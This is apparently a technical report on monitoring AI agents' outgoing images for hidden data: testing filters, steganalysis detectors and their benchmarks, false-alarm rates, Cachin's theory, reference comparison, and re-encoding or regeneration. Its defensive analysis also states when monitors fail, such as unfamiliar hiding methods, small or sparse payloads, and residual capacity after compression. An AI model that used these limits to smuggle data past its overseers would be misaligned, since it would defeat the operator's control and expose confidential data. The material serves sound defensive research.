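An operator can find out what a set of filters catches by sending harmless test files, containing only invented data, through it to an account the operator controls. Payment companies publish dummy card numbers that have a valid checksum but no account behind them, and these make good test data for data loss prevention (DLP) filters.

| Test file | What an alarm would show |
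|---|---|
| A text message with a dummy card number | The filter is on and the rule works |
| A screenshot of the same message | The filter reads text in pictures |
| A report that includes the screenshot | The filter opens pictures inside documents |
| A recording of somebody reading the number aloud | The filter transcribes speech |
| A picture with the number in its metadata | The filter reads parts that a viewer doesn't display |
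| A picture in which a research tool has hidden a random test string | The filter may detect this kind of hidden data |
| A file above the filter's size limit | The system blocks files that it can't inspect |

The text message comes first because the other results mean little if the filter misses it. A moderation model that checks only for violence and similar harms should let every file in the table through, which isn't a fault in the model. The test shows which of the operator's other filters, if any, catch them.

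The operator should run the filter on both the picture with the hidden string and a clean copy. If the filter flags both, it is reacting to something they share, such as the subject of the picture. If it flags only the altered one, the operator should check whether the hidden data or just a larger file size triggered it.

For each file, the operator should record:

- whether each filter accepted the file, rejected it or returned an error
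- whether an alarm went off, and the reason given
- whether the file reached its destination
- whether the file that arrived was identical to the one sent

Testers can check whether a file passed through the filters unchanged by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, before and after. Matching hashes mean the filters passed on the original file, including the hidden string. If the hashes differ, something changed the file on the way, but the hidden string may still have survived.

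One file of each kind isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. If a filter misses all of 30 pictures with hidden data, its true detection rate for similar pictures is probably below 10%. If it misses all of 300, the rate is probably below 1%. Similarly, if none of the 1,400 clean images from a week of the example deployment triggers an alarm, the false-positive rate is probably below about 0.2%, or about one false alarm every two days.

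These figures apply only to the kinds of hidden data in the test. A filter that detects the output of one research tool may miss that of another, and an attacker can choose a method that the operator hasn't tried. A failed test is therefore more informative than a successful one. If a filter misses a payload from a well-known public tool, the operator has no reason to expect it to catch one from a more careful sender.

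The results also go out of date. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that rules based on its scores may need adjusting. An operator should keep the test files and repeat the tests after any change to a filter, the agent's harness or the formats the agent can send.

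## Detecting hidden data with steganalysis

Steganalysis looks for the statistical traces that hidden data leaves in a picture, recording or video. Unlike a content filter, a steganalysis detector doesn't need to read the payload, so it can flag a picture even if the payload is encrypted. It gives each file a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for holding a file back.

### How an image detector works

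A payload may change a colour value by one step out of 255, while the edge of a roof against the sky changes it by a hundred. A detector has to remove the roof before it can find the payload. Most image detectors work in four steps:

1. Suppress the picture's content. A filter predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the difference between the prediction and the true value. These differences make up the noise residual.
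2. Examine the residual. The detector measures how large the differences are and how neighbouring ones relate to each other. A payload slightly disturbs both.
3. Compare the measurements with known examples. In training, the detector processes many clean pictures, along with copies that contain hidden data, and learns which measurements separate the two groups. It can then turn the measurements from a new picture into a score.
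4. Apply a threshold. The operator treats any picture that scores above it as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more payloads but also flags more clean pictures.

*Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple filter for the first step. For each pixel, the filter adds half of each neighbour above, below, left and right, then subtracts a quarter of each diagonal neighbour and the whole of the pixel itself. The result, called the residual, is zero in a plain area or a steady gradient, so a payload's changes stand out there. Raising one pixel by one step, for example, makes the residual −1 at that pixel, ½ at the four nearest pixels and −¼ at the diagonal ones. Photographs also contain camera noise, so a detector can't rely on single pixels and has to look for shifts in the overall pattern.

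Older detectors use hand-designed measurements. The Spatial Rich Model (SRM), for example, collects statistics on how neighbouring pixels relate and passes them to a separate classifier. Newer detectors are neural networks. XuNet, an early one, has a built-in filtering stage, while the later SRNet learns most of its filtering from training examples.

### Results with matched training

*Stego Battlefield* presents SADBench, a benchmark that tests eight detectors against 12 hiding methods. Seven of the methods hide one image inside another, and five hide text. The clean images came from ALASKA#2, a collection built for steganalysis, and DIV2K, a set of high-quality images. In the main test, each detector was trained and tested on the same image collection and hiding method.

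*Stego Battlefield* reports the results as F1 scores. If a detector catches *TP* altered images, misses *FN* and wrongly flags *FP* clean ones, then:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

A perfect detector scores 1. SADBench's test sets contain equal numbers of clean and altered images, so random guessing would score about 0.5, and flagging every image would score 0.67. The table gives the average scores on ALASKA#2.

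| Detector | Hidden pictures | Hidden text | Lowest score for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiaStegNet | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.883 |
| StegNet | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.886 |
| Yedroudj-Net | 0.986 | 0.941 | 0.855 |
| XuNet | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| YeNet | 0.979 | 0.896 | 0.749 |
| ZhuNet | 0.880 | 0.895 | 0.323 |
| SRNet | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.447 |
| SRM with a standard classifier | 0.796 | 0.581 | 0.509 |

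An invisible change can still be easy to detect. The picture-hiding method DeepMIH typically altered colour values by fewer than two steps, yet the detector SiaStegNet scored 0.999 against it. Another detector, SRNet, did no better than guessing on the same images.

Detection also takes little compute. The detectors took about 1.5 milliseconds per image on one Nvidia H100 processor, so checking the example deployment's 200 daily images would take less than a second. Training the detectors took half an hour or less, compared with up to 153 hours for the hiding models.

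However, these payloads were very large. The hidden pictures were the same size as their covers, which is nominally 24 bits per pixel, although the receiver recovers only an approximate copy. Even the smallest hidden picture in a separate test took up 0.375 bits per pixel, almost exactly the load needed to leak the 10 MB customer table through one day's images. SADBench's scores are therefore useful for judging whether steganalysis would detect bulk theft, but much less useful for the theft of a key.

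#### Why the choice of detector matters

Older detection techniques can be much more accurate than they were in SADBench. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (Mallet and Bas, 2026) combined SRM with a different classifier and tested it on five picture-hiding methods, with 2,500 altered images for each. Accuracy exceeded 99% on four methods and was 80% on the fifth. On DeepMIH it was 99.9%, compared with 52% for SADBench's version of SRM. The two studies used different images, classifiers and training procedures, so it's hard to tell which difference was responsible. An operator should try several detectors before concluding that a hiding method is undetectable.

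Mallet and Bas also built a detector that uses only eight numbers per image. It reached 85% accuracy on one hiding method, because a faint version of the hidden picture remains in the fine detail of the cover image. They add that these methods generally use no secret key, so anyone with the right model can extract the hidden picture.

An off-the-shelf tool may miss such payloads entirely. In *StegGNN*, Kumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran the open-source program StegExpose on images made with their own picture-hiding method. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random altered image above a random clean one, was 0.56, where guessing would give 0.5. StegExpose's published AUC on HiNet, another picture-hiding method, is 0.51, yet Mallet and Bas detected HiNet with 99% accuracy. A pass from StegExpose is therefore very weak evidence that an image is clean.

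Kumar and colleagues retrained SRNet on examples of their own method, and it needed only about 100 pairs of clean and altered images to exceed 95% accuracy. They regard the need for such pairs as an obstacle for a monitor. The obstacle is small if the hiding tool is public, because the operator can make the pairs, but serious if the attacker wrote the tool.

### New image sources and unfamiliar methods

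Many of SADBench's high scores collapsed when the test images came from a different collection or a different hiding method.

| Detector | Training | Test | Matched score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegNet | DS on ALASKA#2 | DS on DIV2K | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| SiaStegNet | CLPSTNet on DIV2K | CLPSTNet on ALASKA#2 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| SiaStegNet | HiNet on DIV2K | HiNet on ALASKA#2 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
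| StegNet | RoSteALS on DIV2K | RoSteALS on ALASKA#2 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| StegNet | StegFormer | DeepMIH | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| SiaStegNet | HiDDeN | SteganoGAN | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| XuNet | CRoSS | HiNet | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The high scores in the last column show that detectors sometimes transfer, but an operator can't rely on this. Detectors trained on hidden pictures and tested on hidden text, or the reverse, averaged only 0.10 to 0.30.

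A score below 0.05 is far worse than guessing. On a balanced test, it means that the detector caught no more than about 5% of the altered images. In a deployment, such a detector would raise few or no alarms, and an operator could easily conclude that no data was being hidden.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding*, provide independent evidence that detectors can fail on unfamiliar images and hiding methods. They trained six established detectors on photographs of faces and tested them on three general image collections with hiding methods the detectors had not encountered. Most accuracies were close to 50%, although several detectors did well against one older method.

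Wang and colleagues' own detector did much better, with accuracies from 76.55% to 100%. It uses a network to try to extract a hidden picture from every image. If the image is clean, the network should return something close to the original, so a large difference between input and output is suspicious. The detector can also recover part of the hidden picture, which is much stronger evidence than a score. But Wang and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing results from one of the test collections, so the scores on that collection are less convincing. They also tested only hidden pictures, not text or encrypted data.

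#### Cover-source mismatch

Detectors lose accuracy on new image sources, another case of cover-source mismatch, because processing changes the noise they examine. Camera sensor noise starts out independent from pixel to pixel. Noise reduction blends neighbouring pixels, so their residuals tend to rise and fall together. Sharpening has the opposite effect because it exaggerates differences between neighbours. A detector trained on sharpened photographs may therefore misread smoothed ones, whether or not they carry data.

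Abecidan and colleagues measured this with photographs from three users of the image-sharing site Flickr, each with a different camera. A detector trained on a user's own photographs made errors on only 1% to 3% of them. They then trained detectors on other photographs with the same JPEG compression settings but none of the user's other processing. The table shows each approach's regret, which is the number of percentage points it added to the error rate.

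| Training images | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same JPEG settings only | 37 | 30 | 45 |
| Mixture of eight representative sources | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| Closest source for the whole set | 27 | 17 | 48 |
| Closest source for each image | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| TADA | 7–9 | 6–9 | 24–27 |

With only the JPEG settings matched, the Canon detector was wrong 46% of the time, almost as often as a coin toss. TADA (Target Alignment through Data Adaptation), the method that Abecidan and colleagues developed, reduces the mismatch by imitating the unknown processing:

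1. Collect about 500 images from the new source. Nobody needs to know which of them carry data.
2. Adjust a small image filter until the noise in a separate set of raw photographs resembles the noise in the new images.
3. Run clean photographs through that filter, hide data in copies of them, and train a detector on the results.

TADA worked about equally well whether the 500 images were all clean, all altered or an even mixture, which matters because an operator can't be sure that an agent's past images are clean. The other test conditions were favourable, though. The researchers knew the hiding method, used a large payload, converted all the images to greyscale, and assumed that every image in a set had been processed the same way. The filter can't reproduce resizing, and an error of at least 25% on the Canon photographs would still be too high for most uses.

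Detecting hidden data is often easier for an operator of AI agents than for an investigator with a stranger's photographs. If the agent makes charts with a known program, the operator can run that program on invented data to produce any number of clean charts, add payloads with public tools, and train a detector on charts with and without payloads. A training run takes half an hour, so the operator can repeat this after every software update. Photographs that the agent receives from customers or downloads from the web are harder to check because the operator doesn't know how they were processed.

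No amount of local training prepares a detector for an unfamiliar hiding method. Running several detectors trained on different methods should improve coverage, but *Stego Battlefield* cautions that they can still miss a method absent from all their training data.

### Small payloads

Detection also becomes harder as the payload shrinks. Researchers often report detection error, which is the average of the false-positive rate and the share of altered images missed, at the threshold that minimizes this average. Random guessing gives an error of 50%. *JPEG Steganalysis Based on Steganographic Feature Enhancement and Graph Attention Learning* (2023) reports the following errors for the detector SRNet against J-UNIWARD, a method that hides data in JPEG files, with payloads in bits per non-zero frequency value.

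| Payload | Error at JPEG quality 75 | Error at JPEG quality 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8% | 12.7% |
| 0.4 | 10.7% | 18.5% |
| 0.3 | 12.4% | 28.3% |
| 0.2 | 19.3% | 37.7% |
| 0.1 | 36.2% | 43.7% |

If an image from the example deployment has 200,000 non-zero frequency values, the smallest payload in the table would be 20,000 bits, and 200 such images could carry a customer table in 20 days. Under the square-root law, the same payload rate is easier to detect in a larger image, so detection errors at this size could be lower than those in the table.

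A detector with a 36.2% error is less useful than that figure may suggest, because that error rate depends on accepting a high false-positive rate. If the scores of clean and altered images follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch only about 1% of altered images at a threshold that wrongly flags one clean image in 1,000. A detector with a 5.8% error would catch about half of them.

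*Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) reports a similarly discouraging result for uncompressed images. Even a laboratory detector with unrealistic advantages had less than a one-in-three chance of catching the hiding method HILL at about 0.1 bits per pixel. Newer detectors may do better, but that rate hides about 105,000 bits in a 1,024 by 1,024 image, or more than four pages of text. A 256-bit key spread over a day's images needs about 80,000 times less data per image.

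#### Combining scores from many images

An operator can partly compensate for weak detection by averaging scores across many images. At an error of 36.2%, hidden data raises an image's score by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, which is too little to judge a single image. The average of 200 scores varies about 14 times less than a single score. If all 200 images carried data, their average would be about ten of its own standard deviations higher than expected for clean images, which would be easy to detect.

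The sender can respond by hiding data in fewer images. If only 10 of the 200 carried data, the average would rise by half its standard deviation, which is well within normal variation. Cover-source mismatch can also look like a leak. A software update that raised every score by 0.7 standard deviations would look the same as hidden data in every image, so the operator needs new clean examples after each update.

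### False alarms when hidden data is rare

SADBench's balanced test sets differ greatly from normal traffic, in which almost every image is clean. Suppose a large company's agents send 100,000 images a day, and 10 of them carry hidden data. A detector catches 97% of altered images and wrongly flags 3% of clean ones, which roughly matches SiaStegNet's performance on hidden text. On an average day:

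- it catches 9.7 of the 10 altered images
- it wrongly flags 3% of 99,990 clean images, or about 3,000

Only about one alarm in 310 is correct. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need 250 hours to review one day's alarms. The same detector's F1 score would fall from 0.97 on a balanced test to about 0.006 on this traffic.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hidden data. The table assumes that the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width.

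| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Altered images caught, out of 10 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 9.7 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 7.5 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 5.2 | 34% |

At the strictest threshold, the company would have about 15 alarms a day, a third of them correct. Whether a real detector can achieve this depends on its highest scores for clean images, which may not follow a bell curve. Demonstrating a false-positive rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean images with no false alarms. SADBench's ALASKA#2 test had about 1,440 clean images, so even a perfect result there couldn't rule out a rate of 0.2%.

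A second detector could check each flagged image. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, the two together would catch 9.4 altered images and produce only 90 false alarms. In practice, both examine the same kind of noise and will probably wrongly flag some of the same clean images, so the improvement would be smaller.

Narrowing the search can be more effective. Suppose only 1,000 of the 100,000 images come from agents that have recently read confidential data, and these include all 10 altered images. Checking only those 1,000 would produce about 30 false alarms at the original 3% rate, and a quarter of all alarms would be correct.

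How much a false alarm matters also depends on the response to it. Investigating 3,000 images a day would be unworkable, but software could easily redraw or re-encode that many. An accusation needs other evidence, such as the extracted payload or the code the agent ran, because the score indicates only that the image is statistically unusual.

### Why detection can fail in principle

All these detectors depend on some difference between clean and altered images. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, considered what happens as that difference disappears. In Cachin's model, a monitor receives an item and has to decide whether it came from a sender who hides nothing or from one who hides data. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the innocent sender produces the item *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the hiding sender does. Cachin measured security by the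 relative entropy between the two:

*D* = sum over all *x* of *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

If *D* is zero, both senders produce any given item with the same probability. This is Cachin's definition of perfect security. A monitor that has only the item can't do better than guessing, no matter how much computing power or training data it has.

For example, suppose an honest agent draws 60% of its charts in blue and 40% in green, while a leaking agent uses blue for a 1 and green for a 0. Encrypted data has equal numbers of ones and zeros on average, so the leaking agent uses each colour half the time. *D* is then 0.029 bits per chart, or 2.9 bits for 100 charts. Under Cachin's model, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of honest batches of 100 charts must miss at least 12% of leaking batches. The best actual test, which counts blue charts, misses about 62%. If the honest agent also used each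 colour half the time, *D* would be zero, and counting colours would not help the monitor tell the two agents apart.

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) points out that Cachin's general method makes the two distributions close but usually not equal. The paper builds perfectly secure systems for simplified sources, in which each element depends on a limited number of earlier ones, but photographs are much more complicated than these sources.

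Perfect security is more realistic for generated images, whose distribution the sender may know. The same applies to synthetic speech, for which *Distribution-Preserving Steganography Based on Text-to-Speech Generative Models* (2018) adopts Cachin's measure. Most later work aims for a slightly weaker standard than Cachin's, that no efficient test can detect the hidden data, which makes little practical difference to an operator. *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* (2024) attributes this shift to the difficulty of achieving perfect security.

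According to *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025), current provably secure steganography methods need the generator's exact output probabilities, which many providers keep private to protect their models from copying. An agent that generates images through an outside service may therefore be unable to use these methods, but a malicious add-on that brings its own open model has access to the probabilities.

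#### Tests on generated images

Experiments broadly agree with the theory. *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes* (2025) reports that trained detectors couldn't tell generated images that carried a message from those that didn't. *No Prompt, No Leaks* (2026) found that images were easier to detect when the sender altered them after generation than when they were generated with the data already in them. *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* found that the natural variety created by varied prompts helps to mask the traces of a payload, which may make detection even harder.

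SADBench appears to contradict this, since most of its detectors had near-perfect scores against CRoSS, a method that generates its images. But the clean images in that test were photographs, so a detector could succeed just by recognising that an image was AI-generated. Such a detector would not help an operator whose agent routinely sends generated images for legitimate reasons.

Small flaws in a hiding method can still make it detectable. In *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix*, Levecque, Noirault and colleagues (2025) examined a method that hides about 16,000 bits in each generated image and that ordinary detectors miss. They gave the monitor the same generator and ran it backwards to estimate the random numbers used to create each image. Those numbers were slightly too regular in images that contained hidden data.

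The detection error was 48.4% for a single image, 45% for a batch of 10 and 34% for a batch of 100. If it kept falling at this pace, the monitor would need about 1,600 images to reach an error of 5%. The example deployment would take eight days to produce that many images, and more than 1,000 pages of text could leave in that time. Levecque and colleagues then corrected the flaw in the hiding method, and the error returned to 50% even for batches.

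### Comparing an output with a reference

Cachin's result applies to a monitor that knows only what clean outputs look like in general. An operator who runs the generator can also know which particular picture it should have produced:

1. Software that the agent can't influence chooses the random starting numbers for each picture.
2. It records those numbers with the prompt, the settings and the version of the generator.
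3. Before the picture leaves, the software generates it again from the record.
4. It compares the two versions and holds back any picture that doesn't match.

Rinberg and colleagues' defence against the theft of model weights uses a similar check for text. In Cachin's terms, the reference reduces the set of innocent pictures from all those the generator could make to one. Suppose a sender chooses among 1,024 equally natural pictures to send 10 bits. Adding a reference raises *D* from as little as zero to 10 bits, and the sender escapes detection only if the picture that encodes the message happens to be the reference, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

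In *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang found that detection ranged from near chance for monitors with only the pixels to near perfect for monitors with a reference.

The same approach works for pictures that don't come from a generator. If an agent downloads a photograph and forwards it, the operator can keep the original. If the agent draws a chart, the operator can redraw it from the same figures. Subtracting one version from the other removes the picture's content completely, so the monitor doesn't need a trained detector or a guess about the hiding method.

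The comparison must be strict, even though a regenerated picture may not match exactly because different processors can round numbers differently. If an operator ignored differences of one step up or down in each colour value, a sender would have three choices per value, enough to hide almost 5 million bits in a 1,024 by 1,024 image. The operator can avoid this by generating both versions on identical equipment, or by sending the reference copy instead of the agent's.

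A picture that matches its reference can still carry data in the agent's legitimate choices. An agent that requests ten pictures and sends one can convey up to 3.3 bits through its choice of which one to send. It can also convey data through the wording of the prompt. A log of every request would reveal the nine discarded pictures, but artists and agents both have honest reasons to make several attempts.

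Some outputs have no usable reference for comparison. An outside image service may not let customers fix the random seed, and a photograph may reach the agent through a channel the operator doesn't record. Unless something alters these pictures before they leave, the operator has only statistical detection, which raises false alarms and misses some hidden data.

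## Re-encoding images and audio and measuring what survives

Re-encoding a picture or recording means decoding it and saving it again, usually with some loss of fine detail. An operator can re-encode everything an agent sends without first working out which files carry hidden data. Route Fifty's *Rooting out hidden code in media files* (2016) quotes an early advocate, Anderson of the security company Endgame, who thought detection was "maybe too hard" and proposed recompressing every incoming image with a variation on its original settings.

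Re-encoding removes data by turning many different files into the same one. Suppose a program rounds every 8-bit colour value to one of 64 levels. About four different values become the same level, and the receiver can't tell which of them the sender chose, so the sender loses about two bits per value (log₂ 4). The other six bits remain, because each value can still be any of 64 levels. The program can discard more bits by rounding more coarsely, but people will eventually notice the change.

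The size of the re-encoded file limits how much data it can carry. A 200 KB JPEG can't hold more than 1.6 million bits, whatever the hiding method. That limit helps against bulk theft but would still leave room for more than 6,000 keys in each image.

### Reducing the number of colour levels

Metere hid secrets in either the lowest or the second-lowest bit of an image's blue values. A program then reduced the number of levels each colour value could take, and a receiver tried to read the secret from the same bit position. Guessing would get 50% of the bits right. The PSNR figures in the table follow from the size of the changes Metere reports.

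| Levels per colour | Lowest bit read correctly | Second-lowest bit read correctly | Largest change in a value | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76.7% | 88.9% | 1 step | 55 dB |
| 128 | 50.0% | 100% | 1 step | 51 dB |
| 64 | 50.6% | 50.0% | 2 steps | 46 dB |
| 32 | 50.8% | 51.3% | 4 steps | 41 dB |
| 16 | 52.4% | 52.5% | 8 steps | 34 dB |

With 128 levels, the lowest bit was unreadable, but a secret moved up one bit survived intact. Metere chose 64 levels as the default because it was the mildest setting that reduced recovery to chance in both tests, and the result looked the same as the original at print resolution. At 16 levels, smooth areas show visible bands.

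Metere acknowledges that data hidden one bit higher still gets through. A sender who chooses between neighbouring levels could put one bit in every colour value, or 3.1 million bits in a 1,024 by 1,024 image, at a PSNR of about 39 dB. The example deployment's 200 daily images could then carry almost eight customer tables, the same as the simplest estimate for untreated images. If the sender knows the setting, using 64 levels therefore makes the hidden data coarser and probably easier to detect, but doesn't reduce the amount.

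Treatments that skip some of the values worked less well. When the program reduced only one randomly chosen colour in each pixel to 128 levels, the receiver still read 83.3% of the lowest bits correctly, because two-thirds of the blue values were unchanged and the receiver guessed half of the rest correctly. Metere also tried converting images to the four printing colours and back, which left some pixels unchanged, including any with a colour at its maximum of 255.

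The tests were small, and the comparison of settings used a single artificial image of 128 by 128 pixels, mostly a smooth colour gradient. Metere, the paper's only author, works for Enclawed, which makes the software. Metere tested no robust watermarks. Reducing values to 64 levels would probably not stop one, because a mark that survives JPEG compression has already withstood changes larger than two steps per value. Chunky Seal's 1,024 bits per image could well survive.

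### Why near-chance accuracy is not zero

Metere measures residual capacity as mutual information, the amount that a receiver's reading reveals about the bit the sender embedded. If *X* is the embedded bit and *Y* is the bit the receiver reads, then:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = sum over all *x* and *y* of *p*(*x*,*y*) log₂(*p*(*x*,*y*)/(*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*)))

Here *p*(*x*,*y*) is how often the pair occurs, and *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*) is how often it would occur if the reading were independent of the embedded bit. A receiver who is always right gets one bit per position. A receiver who reads 0 every time gets nothing, even if accuracy is above 50% because most of the embedded bits are 0. A receiver who is always wrong also gets a full bit by reversing every answer, so an accuracy of 0% is as bad for the operator as 100%.

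Suppose a receiver reads 55% of the bits correctly, and zeros and ones are equally common. The two correct combinations each occur 27.5% of the time, and the two incorrect ones 22.5%. The mutual information is:

0.55 log₂(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 log₂(0.45/0.5) = 0.0072 bits per position

A 1,024 by 1,024 colour image has 3,145,728 positions, so it could still carry about 22,700 bits, or 88 keys. The receiver recovers them with error correction. In the simplest version, the sender repeats each message bit at 1,000 positions and the receiver takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong less than once in 1,000 times, so about 3,100 bits arrive almost without error. Better codes come closer to 22,700. At that rate, the example deployment's images could carry about 190 pages of text a day.

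#### How many trials a claim of zero needs

For accuracies close to 50%, the capacity per position is roughly 2.9 times the square of the excess, where 55% counts as an excess of 0.05. Suppose an operator tests *N* random bits and the receiver gets exactly half of them right. The 95% margin of error is 0.98/√*N*, so the true capacity could be as high as 2.8/*N* bits per position. The number of test bits therefore depends on how small a leak the operator wants to rule out:

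| Claim about 1,024 by 1,024 images | Test bits needed |
|---|---|
| Less than one key a day from 200 images | About 7 million |
| Less than one bit from each image | About 9 million |
| Less than one bit a day from 200 images | About 1.8 billion |

Nine million bits would fill only three images at one bit per colour value, but the operator should spread them over many more. Bits in the same image tend to survive or fail together, so they aren't independent trials. No finite number of trials can show that a capacity is exactly zero.

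In Metere's comparison of settings, a secret that filled the image's blue channel would have been 16,384 bits long. For a test of that length, the margin of error on the 50.6% result at 64 levels reaches about 51.4%. At 51.4%, a 1,024 by 1,024 image could carry about 1,700 bits, or more than six keys. Metere's reported capacity reduction of 100% is an estimate and doesn't rule out a leak of this size. Random variation makes mutual information look slightly too high in a small sample, so the calculation subtracts a standard correction and counts any negative result as zero.

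This measurement also covers only the receiver tested. At 128 levels, the receiver who read the lowest bit scored exactly 50%, while all the data in the second-lowest bit was still in the file. Mutual information calculated from one receiver's readings is therefore a lower bound on what the file carries. An operator needs to test several hiding methods, including some whose designers know which processing the operator uses.

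### Adding noise, resizing and JPEG compression

Adding random noise to drown out a payload damages the picture a lot and gives little protection. Suppose the sender and the operator each change colour values by about two steps, which corresponds to 42 dB. If both changes behave like Gaussian noise, Shannon's formula gives a capacity of ½ log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per value, where *S* is the power of the sender's changes and *N* is the power of the operator's. The two are equal here, so the capacity is half a bit per value, or 1.6 million bits in a 1,024 by 1,024 image. Petrov and colleagues cite a 1983 result by Costa showing that, in this idealised setting, the capacity is the same even if the receiver has never seen the original picture.

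To cut the capacity to 1,000 bits, the operator would have to add noise almost 50 times as strong as the sender's changes. That noise would typically shift colour values by 95 steps out of 255, which would ruin the picture.

Resizing and JPEG compression destroy more because they discard fine detail. *Stego Battlefield* tested both, along with sharpening and reducing only colour detail, on images from DIV2K. The resizing test shrank each image to 75% of its size and enlarged it again. The paper's text gives the JPEG quality as 95, but its tables give 75, so it is unclear how strong the compression was.

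Three of the five methods for hiding text recovered between 74% and 92% of messages exactly from unprocessed images. After resizing, JPEG compression or the loss of colour detail, none of them recovered any message exactly. Sharpening did much less damage, and the best method, CLPSTNet, still recovered 92%.

Counting only the messages recovered without errors can make a control look more effective than it is. After resizing, CLPSTNet's receiver still read about 85% of the bits correctly. If the errors fell at random and the message bits were unpredictable, a sender who added error correction could still use almost 40% of the capacity.

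That figure is probably too high, because the messages were English sentences, whose bits are partly predictable. For example, the first bit of every character is 0 in the usual encoding of English text. RoSteALS, another of the methods, got about 70% of the bits right under every kind of processing but never recovered a message. Its receiver may have been producing typical text rather than reading any data. Operators can avoid inflated scores like these by testing with random payloads, as Metere did.

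The methods that hide one picture inside another gave more varied results. The match between DeepMIH's recovered pictures and the originals fell from 47 dB before processing to about 10 dB after resizing or JPEG compression. Sharpening did not affect PRIS, but resizing reduced its match from 30 dB to 6 dB. CRoSS, which generates its images, had a poor match of 19.1 dB before processing but stayed above 18.6 dB through all four kinds of processing. Its secret presumably affects broad features of the generated image, which ordinary processing is designed to preserve.

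### Regenerating a picture with a neural model

Regeneration replaces a picture's fine detail with detail generated by a neural network. Usually, a program adds noise to the picture and a diffusion model then removes the noise. The model restores the kind of detail that pictures normally have, which doesn't include the payload.

In *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*, Robinette, Moyer and Johnson (2023) argue that noise and filters degrade images badly and fail against neural hiding methods. They added half of a diffusion model's full range of noise to 1,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with another picture hidden inside, and then used the model to remove the noise. They counted the process as successful if the cleaned image had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original cover and the recovered secret had a correlation of at most 0.30 with the true one. The process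 met this standard for all three hiding methods, and the squared error in the cleaned images was about half that of an earlier neural approach. However, a correlation of 0.30 still leaves some of the hidden information, and images this small have little detail to lose.

In *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*, Frants and Agaian (2025) compared regeneration with ordinary processing. They made 64 images of 256 by 256 pixels with Pulsar, a method that hides data while a diffusion model generates a picture. Each image carried 65,536 bits before processing.

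Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization (ADS) adds a little noise to the picture and finds the small change that would most disrupt the diffusion model's reconstruction of it. It makes that change and then removes the noise in one step. A colour-aware version changes the red, green and blue values of each pixel together, which reduces coloured speckles.

Frants and Agaian counted decoding as a failure if the receiver got more than 48% of the bits wrong. The last column of the table gives the capacity implied by their average error rates, assuming a random payload and independent errors.

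| Processing | Images that failed to decode | Bits read wrongly | PSNR | Possible residual capacity per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 28.8% | No change | 8,800 bits |
| One-step regeneration | 7.8% | 47.0% | 50.5 dB | 170 bits |
| Light blur | 12.5% | 47.1% | 38.4 dB | 160 bits |
| Shrinking to 224 pixels and back | 59.4% | 48.2% | 36.3 dB | 63 bits |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89.1% | 48.5% | 43.4 dB | 41 bits |
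| ADS, colour-aware | 98.4% | 48.6% | 46.3 dB | 39 bits |
| Strong blur | 100% | 49.0% | 30.4 dB | 18 bits |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 100% | 49.3% | 37.5 dB | 10 bits |
| ADS, basic | 100% | 49.5% | 43.8 dB | 6 bits |

JPEG compression worked well for such a simple control. At quality 90, it prevented decoding in more images than resizing did, and it changed the picture less. At quality 70, it prevented decoding in all of them, though basic ADS did the same with much less distortion. Regeneration with very little noise barely interfered with decoding, so an operator can't assume that every pass through a neural model will remove a payload.

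Some information could get through despite the 100% failure rate. The average error rate was 49.3%, clearly below the 50% expected if nothing survived, since chance would move the average by only about 0.05 percentage points over the 4.2 million bits tested. If the payload was random, 200 images compressed at quality 70 could carry about 1,900 bits, enough for seven keys, but the sender would need a much stronger error-correcting code than Pulsar's.

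ADS took 83 milliseconds per image on a gaming graphics card, compared with about 2 milliseconds for JPEG. Even if the time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, the example deployment's daily images would take less than five minutes to process. A bigger limitation is that Frants and Agaian tested only one hiding method, which nobody had adapted to ADS. They also passed the processed images directly to the receiver, without the rounding that saving an ordinary image file would cause.

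#### Data in what the picture shows

Regeneration preserves a picture's visible content, including any message in it. *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (2025) demonstrates this with a box placed at the top, right, bottom or left of a picture. The choice of position carries two bits, which survive because regeneration doesn't move the box.

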